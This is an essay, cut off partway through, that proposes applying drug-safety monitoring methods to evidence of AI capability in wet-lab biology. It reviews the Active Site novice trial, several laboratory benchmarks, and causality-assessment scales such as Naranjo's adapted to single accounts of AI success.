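# Monitoring what AI can do in laboratory science after release: lessons from drug safety

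## Drug safety monitoring and why evidence of AI capability in laboratories comes late

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines, and most of it happens after a regulator has approved a medicine for sale. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, and specialists search the reports for harms that the clinical trials were too small or too short to show. The reports arrive early and cost little to collect, but a single report is weak evidence.

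Evidence of what AI systems can do in a biology or chemistry laboratory is much like evidence of drug safety. A model may suggest a change to an experiment in an afternoon, but the scientist may need months to find out whether the change helped. In the meantime there are anecdotes, such as one group reporting that a model helped restart a stalled project and another that the same model delayed its work by three weeks. Drug safety monitoring offers methods for collecting, counting and checking such reports. As of December 2026, no public system seems to do this for AI in laboratory science, so the comparison describes existing practice for drugs but is largely a proposal for AI.

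Capability here means what an AI system can do, or enable a user to do, when someone uses it well. Uplift means how much better people perform a task with AI than with the other resources they would have used. A model can have a capability and still give a user no uplift, for instance if she would have found the same answer in a manual. A wet lab is a laboratory where people or robots handle physical samples, cells or chemicals; Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) contrasts it with the dry lab, where the work is computing and data analysis. A slow-feedback field is a science in which checking whether an idea or instruction was right takes weeks to years and requires physical work.

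### How long an answer takes

Evidence of AI capability arrives fastest in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Lean's kernel, a small trusted component, must accept each proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers also advise running several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one checker accepted the full exported proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds and another in 27 minutes 42 seconds. Compiling the source and running the remaining checks took longer,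 but the Lean and Mathlib communities still certified the result one day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), before mathematicians had worked out what its new ideas were.

Proof alone cannot verify a claim about cells or compounds. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that an AI mathematician can prove that a conclusion follows from a model of the world, but only experiments can show that the model fits the world.

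Molecular cloning, the routine job of joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to copy them, is among the faster kinds of wet-lab work. *Protocol for genomic surveillance of Plasmodium falciparum antigens*, a laboratory guide for tracking a malaria parasite, allows two to three days for a cloning step. In the experiment reported in OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), each cycle took a day or two. The model GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variants of a standard cloning reaction, scientists ran them, and the best results went into the next request. After five rounds, and a separate single round on the step that gets the DNA into bacteria, the combined changes yielded 79 times as many verified clones from the same amount of DNA.

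Five rounds run in sequence take five to ten days at the bench, not counting repeat measurements. The first screen measured each reaction only once, and when the team retested the top eight, many showed smaller effects. OpenAI suspects that some reactions varied so much from run to run that one lucky result could carry a whole family of them into later rounds. A scientist who had written up the best result after the second round could have overstated the gain without being dishonest.

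New materials have no standard timetable. Making and measuring a candidate can take days. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported 41 new compounds after 17 days of operation in 2023. Whether the products were the intended compounds, and whether they were new, remained in dispute for months, and the paper later needed a correction. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) cites that correction as a reason people must still audit how an automated laboratory identifies its products and what it counts as novel. A reasonable guess is that a sample takes days to weeks and a claim that other chemists accept takes months or more, but this guess rests largely on one case.

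*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* estimates that a drug takes about 10.5 years to go from the first human trials to approval, using data from 2011 to 2020: 2.3 years in phase I, 3.6 in phase II, 3.3 in phase III and 1.3 with the regulator. *Timelines of translational science* reports a lower median of 8 years, with a range from 4 to 20, and a median of 36 years from the beginnings of a technology to the first drug based on it. All these figures describe drugs that were approved, and few candidates are. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) repeats the US Food and Drug Administration's rough success rates: about 70% of drugs move on from phase I, 33% from phase II and 25 to 30% from phase III. At those rates, six or seven candidates in a hundred get through all three phases.

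Failures tend to show up sooner than approvals. Some AI-designed candidates have already dropped out in phases I and II, according to AIAIAI.FYI, while none had full US approval as of October 2026. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in what it calls the first phase III trial of a drug driven by generative AI. At the average pace, a regulator would decide on that drug in about 2031.

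*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, makes the same distinction: where an easy and exact check exists, the gap between producing an idea and verifying it nearly disappears, and elsewhere verification becomes the limiting step. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, adds that in biomedicine each test is also only partly informative, because a failed experiment may mean that the idea was wrong or that the cells were in poor condition. She describes the loop between hypothesis and experiment as "still often anecdotal", although laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems.

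### Late records and tests with a ceiling

The scientific record is an alternative to individual accounts, but it provides evidence late. Most earlier work on AI's effect on science relied on publications, citations and patent filings, according to *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT among others. The study calls these "finalized outputs that arrive with a lag" and adds that they track AI adoption imperfectly. A paper appears only after the experiment, the repeats, the writing and usually the review, and a failed attempt often produces no paper. The lag may be growing, since Codreanu, Imas and colleagues see the bottleneck in research moving towards physical experiments.

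Testing the models directly is much faster. An evaluator gives the model difficult questions, compares its answers with those of experts, and has a score the same day. *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, which Seth Donoughe wrote on stepping down as head of the AI group at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, explains why this will stop working. Experts write the questions and other experts check the answers, so the test covers only what experts already know. Once a model outperforms the best of them, they can no longer supply the correct answers, and the test can no longer show which of two models is better. Harder questions postpone the problem. SecureBio, which builds such tests, has a benchmark on which experts score under 15%, partly because the answers often depend on unpublished insights, but someone still had to have each insight before it could be used in a question.

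As a remedy, Donoughe proposes setting tasks that no expert can do but whose answers people can verify, such as predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has run. This is a good idea for biology, which has many unpredictable systems, though grading the answer takes as long as running the experiment. He concedes that the method cannot grade new ideas, judgments, theories or choices of research direction, which he thinks make up the most consequential science. The test of their value, he writes, is "typically far off and diffuse".

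The argument about ceilings applies to each kind of question as models surpass the experts on it, and a model can surpass them at planning an experiment while remaining useless at the bench. The argument therefore holds even if much of a biologist's skill is manual or rests on intuitions that nobody can write down, and the ceiling for that skill is a long way off. Donoughe calls this an open empirical question. His group has found that scientists tend to overestimate both their own abilities and the difficulty of putting their knowledge into words, but he gives no figures.

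### Watching medicines after approval

Regulators monitor medicines after approval because pre-approval trials leave gaps in the evidence that cannot be filled beforehand. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, list the main gaps. Trials generally have no more than 3,000 participants, and they tend to exclude the very young, the old, people with several illnesses and people who take other drugs. Once the medicine is on sale, people in all these groups take it, at varying doses and for longer than any trial lasted.

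Much of what regulators then learn begins with a spontaneous report, an unsolicited account from someone who suspects that a product caused an adverse event. Patients, carers, nurses and doctors can all send one. Regulators also receive mandatory reports. A useful report gives the drug, dose and dates, describes the reaction and its outcome, and lists the patient's other medicines. The reports go into large databases, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System and the European Medicines Agency's EudraVigilance.

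A drug safety report records a suspicion that a drug harmed a patient, who may instead have fallen ill from the disease, another drug or something unrelated. Specialists look for a signal, which is information that suggests a new link between a product and an event and is strong enough to investigate but not yet proof. After an investigation, a regulator may change the warnings on the label or, in some cases, take the drug off the market. The AI equivalent of a drug safety report would be a capability report, a structured account of what a system did or failed to do in a real scientific task.

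### The arithmetic of small trials

If an event happens to a share p of the people who take a drug, a trial of n people has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including at least one case. For an event that affects 1 person in 1,000, that chance reaches 95% at n = 2,995, when 0.999ⁿ falls to 0.05. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to approximate this, taking 3/p as the number of people needed for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. A trial of 3,000 patients is therefore just large enough for a 1-in-1,000 event, but it has a 26% chance of including any cases of a 1-in-10,000 event.

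Seeing an event once also doesn't show that the drug caused it. Suppose the event happens to 1 person in 1,000 without the drug and 2 in 1,000 with it. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial needs roughly 23,500 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Laboratory trials of AI are far smaller. The largest public one, run by the research organisation Active Site and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 77 novices access to AI models for eight weeks. If, to take a hypothetical figure, 1 user in 200 could achieve something unusual with those models, a random group of 77 would have about a 32% chance (1 − 0.995⁷⁷) of including at least one such person. A 95% chance would take 598 people. A group of 77 has a 95% chance of including someone with a given ability only if at least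 1 user in 26 has it.

The trial's chance of revealing the unusual ability is lower than 32%, because it could include such a person without seeing what she can do. She would need a task open-ended enough to show it, and eight weeks might be too short. She might also be an experienced biologist, whom a trial of novices would not enrol. The trial's purpose was to compare typical results with and without AI, so these limits are not faults in it. But among 100,000 users, the same invented rate gives 500 people who could do the unusual thing, and some of them may do it and talk about it well before any trial includes one.

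### From medicines to AI, and where the comparison is inexact

The idea of applying these methods to AI comes from healthcare. Peter Embí, a professor of biomedical informatics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" in 2021. Embí (2024), in *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance*, defines it as the methods for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. Balendran and colleagues, writing in *npj Digital Medicine*, asked what each practice in drug monitoring would require for a hospital's AI system. They covered evaluation after approval, case reports, shared vocabularies, tests of causality and the publication of known problems. A case report, for instance, would have to record the software version, the equipment that fed it data and the sequence of events before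 the error. They think the approach also applies outside healthcare, but do not work out how.

They cover errors, but in laboratory science the event to watch for may be a success, so a report has to establish that the success was real. A patient with liver failure has clearly been harmed, even if the cause is unknown. But a scientist who reports that a model solved her problem may be wrong about the solution, and she may not find out for a year.

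AI models also change much faster than drugs. A drug is the same molecule in its tenth year on the market as in its first, so reports about it can accumulate. Developers replace AI models within months. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, and a cautious drug-style investigation would take longer than that. The model may no longer be in use by the time a signal is firm. The signal can still be useful because a newer model can often do what an older one did, but someone has to test that assumption each time. Balendran and colleagues add that an AI system's performance depends more on its surroundings than a drug's does, including the workflow and other software in use. In a laboratory, it also depends on the user's skill.

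Finally, side effects are almost always unwanted, but the same AI capability can be welcome in one laboratory and dangerous in another. A model that helps a beginner through a difficult virology procedure is useful both to a vaccine developer and to someone planning an attack. OpenAI gave this as its reason for using a harmless test system and limiting the task in its cloning experiment. A drug regulator that confirms a side effect wants every doctor to know about it, but a body that confirmed such a capability might have good reason to tell the developer and the government first and to keep the details out of the public record.

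## What laboratory trials and benchmarks show, and when

Controlled evidence on AI in the laboratory comes mainly from trials, in which people attempt real experiments with or without AI, and from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that can be given to any model. Benchmark scores come quickly, but the only large public trial was published nearly eight months after its laboratory work began. A reanalysis that changes how its results should be interpreted came out almost nine months after publication.

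### The Active Site trial

Active Site ran its trial because benchmark scores had become hard to interpret. One of the trial's researchers wrote for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was unclear whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not do without it.

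Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June 26 and August 22, 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each task, safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI, but no instruction in the laboratory methods, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some biology questions.

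The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, molecular cloning, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three made up the core workflow, a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who graded their samples did not, because two couriers collected both groups' samples and shuffled them together. The team registered its main outcome before the trial began.

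That outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because only nine people completed the tasks, the data are about as consistent with AI greatly reducing completion as with AI greatly increasing it.

The researchers had expected many more people to finish, and planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would. In a companion survey, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. With only 6.6% of the internet group finishing, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula,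 an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 250 people in each group.

Cell culture gave the best result for AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. The P value was 0.059, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger, 79.7% compared with 62.5%, with a P value of 0.025. This second result is less convincing than it looks, because people may have dropped out because of how their work was going, so leaving them out partly undoes the randomization. The team also tested several tasks without using a stricter threshold to account for that.

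Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model because so few people finished the harder ones. The model accounted for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI raised the success rate at all. If 25 in 100 people would finish a task with the internet alone, about 36 would finish it with AI according to this estimate, with an interval from about 19 to 66. The team added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

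The intermediate steps look better for AI. The researchers divided the four later tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 steps, while slightly more people completed the final step of cloning without AI. These results are not independent, because if more people in one group get past one step of a task, more of them will usually get past the next. In a model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI users got further was 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

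Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is fair if "large" means more than about 2.6-fold and the conclusion is limited to novices using mid-2025 models. The trial provides little evidence about what a skilled user could get from the same models. AI use within the group ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and 40% of the group never showed a model a picture of their work. However, heavier users did no better at cell culture, so more use alone was not enough.

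### The advice behind the cloning failures

Cloning starts with planning at a computer, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often got this wrong, and that people with AI requested materials sooner but chose correctly about as often as people without it. Even so, the original data suggested that planning was not the main obstacle. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, 56 of those requests counted as correct, and only 12 people ended up with the right products. Almost four in five people with a workable plan seemed to have failed at the bench.

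*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, compared the requests with the participants' notebooks. Many people had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. The analysts therefore reclassified everyone by what they had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong pieces, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people, instead of 56, who could have succeeded at the bench. Twelve of them did, so the success rate at the bench was 41% instead of 21%.

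Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, since the people who chose the wrong pieces might also have been worse at the practical work. Seventeen people failed with a workable plan, so practical skill was still a serious obstacle, but poor advice seems to have been one too. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. This rough calculation is generous and covers only one of the three core tasks.

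The analysts also report that the 2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models performed much worse on badly written prompts. This matters a great deal for novices, who often don't know which details to include. Rodriguez and colleagues infer that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. That seems likely, but better advice from a model doesn't show that novices would get better results at the bench.

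The trial's result is still null, since the comparison remains four people against five and the 41% figure describes only the AI group. These findings do, however, change how long one should expect the null result to last. Better models could help novices because the difficulty was not only a lack of tacit knowledge, the kind of skill that people acquire by practice and struggle to put into words. Some readers took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on such knowledge. But cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard for this reason, went well for more than half of the people without AI. Far fewer people managed cloning, where part of the problem was a planning error that a better model could prevent. The trial is therefore good evidence about novices using mid-2025 models but weak evidence about novices using the models of late 2026.

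### Novices on computer-based tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but set them biology problems that they could solve at a computer. They allowed up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

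The lower bound of that interval is just above the upper bound of the interval for Active Site's pooled estimate. The comparison is rough because the two ratios come from different people doing different tasks, but it suggests that models of that generation helped novices much more with working out answers than with finishing experiments.

The multiplier is also hard to interpret without the baseline. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so the assisted novices still got roughly five in six answers wrong. The questions were hard, and on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores the assisted novices beat the experts, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so some novices must have rejected good answers or failed to ask for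 them.

The study was also small. Ten people without a science or engineering background alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 people with a technical background typically did one long coding task each. All the participants knew whether they had AI, and a few found questions from two of the benchmarks online. These flaws probably don't explain a fourfold difference, but they make the exact figure of 4.16 less certain. The researchers graded participants' answers and didn't require them to make anything.

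### Writing instructions for a robot

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, models that can use software tools over many steps, could do practical molecular biology tasks. One task was to design pieces of DNA that fit together, and another was to write a program for a robot that moves small volumes of liquid. The third concerned the safeguards that DNA suppliers use against misuse.

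The researchers compared the agents with biologists who could program and had a doctorate or similar experience. The biologists had up to five hours per task and no AI. Their average scores on the three tasks were 0.33, 0.20 and 0.22 out of 1, and every agent beat the median biologist on every task. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got perfect scores on the robot task in all ten runs. The biologists' low scores partly reflect programming errors, so they aren't a good measure of how well biologists understand cloning.

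Those scores come from software that checks the answers. The team then tried the robot task in a real laboratory with an older model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A person gave the model the instructions for a commercial kit, photographs of the robot's work surface and the positions of the materials. The model wrote the program, and when the robot's software rejected it, the person passed back the error message without correcting anything. The robot assembled the DNA in three separate experiments, and sequencing showed that the product was correct each time.

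This is a real laboratory outcome, which most benchmarks don't measure. But it is narrow, because the procedure was standard and the model did not have to decide what to build or why. Three successes in three attempts is a good result, but a system that works only 37% of the time would still get three out of three about one time in 20.

The models did better in the laboratory than in the simulated test. Liu and colleagues think this is because the models often didn't check their work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory they had to fix their programs before the robot would run them. A benchmark can therefore understate as well as overstate what a model can do in practice.

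### Reading results and choosing experiments

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, which tests whether agents can decide what messy results mean, as scientists do in much of their work. OpenAI and the enzyme-design company Ligo took 100 tasks from real experiments. In each task, an agent gets raw material such as a microscope image, a plate of bacterial colonies or instrument readings, and has to interpret it, spot errors or decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

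OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on a set of laboratory tasks, and its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%, according to Sina's Chinese article *AI科学家的最后一关* ("The AI Scientist's Last Hurdle", 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The mistakes on the laboratory tasks were often basic. In one task, Astra correctly distinguished two patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as others, and its total was about 12% too high.

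The first of those errors could have led a laboratory to spend several days working on the wrong colony. BioBasicsBench cannot measure such lost time, because the experiments were already over when the agent saw the data. It measures one skill that a useful laboratory assistant needs. A model with a mediocre score may still be a good help to a scientist who checks the images herself, but it may not be to an automated laboratory where nobody checks them.

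The biotechnology company Gamow Labs tested a later step, choosing what to do next, in *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026). The benchmark has 20 tasks built from the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics. (LAB-Bench, with a hyphen, is an older and unrelated set of questions.) Each task gives the agent the records that existed at a decision point. Graders then use 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task to compare the agent's answer with the laboratory's own interpretation and decision.

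GPT-6 Astra passed 40.8% of the criteria on average and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 40.5%. The five agents tested did best at identifying what a piece of evidence was, passing 47% of those criteria, and worst at choosing, committing or ranking, passing 21%. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

Reilly and colleagues then took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing to evidence that the agent already had. GPT-6 Astra got all five right, though it attempted each only once. In one case it had designed the right experiment but ranked it second, and the hint told it to rank first the test that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but do not reliably use it. This may be right, but whoever wrote the hints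 knew what the laboratory had decided, whereas a user who is stuck does not know which sentence to add. An experienced biologist might well add it out of habit, and would then get far more out of the model than its score suggests.

LabBench also scores agents by an unusual standard, their agreement with a laboratory's decision. Laboratories can choose badly, so an agent that proposes a better experiment could lose points for it. Finding out which experiment was better would require running both, which would take weeks or months. Gamow Labs offers to produce such tasks for partners, so it has an interest in showing that agents need them.

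### Experiments in automated laboratories

A month after LabBench, a large collaboration released AI Scientists' Last Exam, or AISLE, which lets models run experiments. Sina describes how the team connected seven models to automated laboratories at two sites. A model proposed a recipe, machines made and measured it, and the model used the result to propose the next one. The researchers completed 4,079 physical experiments this way in 46,626 minutes of machine time, or about 11 minutes per experiment.

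They achieved that speed by choosing simple chemistry, such as mixing solutions to reach a target colour or acidity, but the models still struggled. Most tasks allowed 12 rounds of experiments. With four ingredients, the models met the strict target in 3 of 54 runs in Sydney and 15 times on the corresponding task in Singapore. With eight ingredients, they never met it in 54 runs. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimization in simulation and 16.46 in the real laboratory.

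The team also introduced a hidden fault in the liquid handling partway through some runs, and the models got back to the target in 12 of these 20 runs. Claude noticed that an old recipe no longer gave the same result and concluded that the system had changed, but it kept mixing data from before and after the change and recovered only in the last round. Gemini, which had the best optimization score until then, did not recover in any of its three runs. A question with a fixed answer would be unlikely to reveal this kind of weakness.

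The same gap between knowledge and practice appears with other instruments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, cites a 2025 study of atomic-force microscopy, a method for imaging surfaces at very small scales. The researchers in that study found that how well a model answered questions about the field did not reliably predict how well it did the laboratory work.

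Models can be useful in automated laboratories despite their low scores on AISLE. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 recipes for making protein without living cells. After six rounds, the cost of making a given amount of protein was about 40% below the previous best, Sina reports. That project had far more experiments to learn from than the 12 rounds of a typical AISLE task. It also looked for any improvement, while AISLE required the model to hit a strict target. Together, the results show how much a judgment of a model can depend on the number of attempts it gets.

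These automated tests are the nearest thing to a quick laboratory trial, but they only suit experiments that machines can repeat cheaply, which excludes most cell biology. They also do not measure uplift unless scientists also attempt the same problem without the model.

### How far the trials lag behind the models

Active Site's trial began with some of the newest models, and the team added others as they came out. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. The results therefore mostly reflect the models available in June 2025.

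| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 26, 2025 | The trial begins with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 |
| August 7, 2025 | Participants get access to GPT-5 |
| August 18, 2025 | Participants get access to Claude Opus 4.1 |
| August 22, 2025 | The trial ends |
| February 18, 2026 | Hong and colleagues publish the results |
| September 28, 2026 | Reilly and colleagues publish scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 |
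| November 6, 2026 | Rodriguez and colleagues publish the reanalysis, and OpenAI releases BioBasicsBench |

When Hong and colleagues published their results, they were already citing documents for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, none of which their participants had used. By the time of the reanalysis, more than 16 months after the first session, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

Most of the delay came after the laboratory work ended. That work took 57 days, and publication came 180 days later. Some of the 180 days went into necessary work. For example, an independent committee had to decide whose attendance was good enough for the secondary analysis, and an advisory board had to consider the risks of publication before approving the paper. Still, a team that prepared its analysis in advance and released a short summary early could perhaps report within a month or two of the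 last session. If the team also coded the notebooks and conversation logs during the trial, it might find a planning error like the one in the cloning task within weeks.

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) gives a broader idea of how quickly such results go out of date. Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By September 2026, 44% of the findings had expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Another 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings described failures that newer models no longer show, such as inventing references or miscounting letters.

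The wrong advice in Active Site's cloning task resembles the findings that went out of date. Novices' difficulty in keeping cells alive may last longer, since a new model does not improve their manual skill. Queen and Zou could retest old claims by sending the same prompts to new models, but nobody can rerun a laboratory trial that way. The easiest partial substitute is to reuse the trial's records, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, by finding the decisions on which participants failed and checking whether newer models give better advice on them. That could update one part of an old trial in days. A new trial would still be needed to find out whether people would follow the better advice and succeed with it.

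### Trials with experienced scientists

As of December 2026, no newer public trial on the scale of Active Site's seems to have appeared, and no public trial of any size seems to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists at the bench. Hong and colleagues write that earlier hands-on studies were rare, and that they had at most ten participants or used short tasks. AI developers have tested trained biologists, but mostly by grading written answers and plans.

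This is a large gap, because novices probably don't get the most from these models. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can recognise a wrong answer, ask a more precise question and fit a useful suggestion into work she already understands. There are hints of this in LabBench too. If this is right, a trial of novices could show almost no effect even while experienced users of the same models were making real progress.

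The existing laboratory successes do not supply the missing evidence. OpenAI's cloning experiment, for instance, does not show how much progress similar scientists would have made in the same time without GPT-5.

A trial of experts would be harder to run than Active Site's trial of beginners. Experts differ more from each other, they cost more to recruit, and the problems on which they most want help may take months. Researchers could reduce the effect of differences between experts by having each one work on several comparable problems, with AI allowed on a random half. They could shorten the trial by grading intermediate results. But if the tasks are short and standard enough to finish in eight weeks, an experienced biologist may be able to do them without help. If the trial uses her real research problems, it may not produce results until two or three more generations of models have come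 out.

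## Judging a single account of AI success

Without trials of experienced scientists, most evidence about what they can do with AI comes from individual accounts. Drug monitors routinely work with such accounts. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's database received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011. To judge a report, a monitor makes a causality assessment, a structured judgment of how likely it is that the product caused the event in that case.

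### How drug monitors judge one case

An assessor starts with the timing and other possible explanations. If a patient developed a rash two days after starting an antibiotic, the assessor asks whether that interval is plausible for the drug, and whether an infection or another medicine could have caused the rash. The assessor then considers dechallenge, which means stopping the drug and is positive if the rash fades. Rechallenge means giving the drug again, and is positive if the rash returns. A reaction that comes and goes with the drug is hard to attribute to anything else.

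Both tests have limits. A stroke or a birth defect doesn't go away when the patient stops the drug, and some rashes fade even if the patient keeps taking it. After a serious reaction, doctors rarely give the drug again on purpose, because it could injure or kill the patient.

The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden publish a widely used set of six categories, the WHO-UMC system, for judging whether a drug caused an event. A case is "certain" only if the timing is plausible, no disease or other drug can explain the event, the patient's response to stopping the drug makes sense, and the event is a specific, recognised medical phenomenon. The assessor may also require that the event recur when the patient takes the drug again. A case is "probable" if other explanations are unlikely, and "possible" if the timing is reasonable but a disease or another drug could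 also explain the event. It is "unlikely" if the timing makes a link improbable and there are other plausible explanations. "Conditional" cases need more data before anyone can judge them. "Unassessable" cases contain too little or contradictory information, and nobody can fill the gaps.

Under the WHO-UMC system, the assessor decides how to weigh the evidence. The Naranjo scale, published in 1981 by a Toronto group led by the pharmacologist Cláudio Naranjo, assigns points to the answers to ten questions, with zero for "don't know". Totals run from −4 to 13. A total of 9 or more classes the drug as a definite cause, 5 to 8 as a probable one, 1 to 4 as a possible one, and 0 or less as a doubtful one. For example, a reaction that followed the drug (+2), faded when the patient stopped taking it (+1) and had no other apparent cause (+2) scores 5, just enough for "probable".

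The right-hand column of this table gives the closest equivalent question about AI. The column is only a suggestion, since no monitoring body seems to use the scale this way.

| Question about the drug | Yes | No | Closest question about an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Have others shown that the model can do this kind of task? |
| Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | Did the advice come before the result? |
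| Did the patient improve after stopping the drug? | +1 | 0 | No good equivalent |
| Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Does a new session of the same model give the same advice? |
| Could other causes explain the event? | −1 | +2 | Would the scientist have succeeded anyway? |
| Did the reaction return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Does an older model, or no model, do as well? |
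| Did tests find toxic levels of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | Loose equivalent: did the scientist actually follow the advice? |
| Did the reaction change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Loose equivalent: does a stronger model or a longer run do better? |
| Has the patient reacted to similar drugs before? | +1 | 0 | No good equivalent |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Has someone measured the result, and has another laboratory reproduced it? |

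### How well assessors agree

Two assessors often reach different conclusions about the same case. Naranjo's group asked two physicians and four pharmacists to classify 63 suspected reactions by judgment alone, and their agreement ranged from 38% to 63%. When the same people used the group's scale some weeks later, agreement rose to between 83% and 92%. Higher agreement doesn't show that the scale is accurate, because people who follow the same rules will agree more often even if the rules are wrong. For most individual reactions, nobody can find out the true cause.

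Lopez and colleagues provide a more recent measurement, although they compared AI-assisted scores with expert ones, not experts with each other. Their 215 reports contained 1,562 drug-event pairs, because many patients take several drugs and have several complaints. An assessor scored each pair using evidence that AI agents had gathered. The team compared these scores with a reference that a junior assessor and a senior expert had agreed on.

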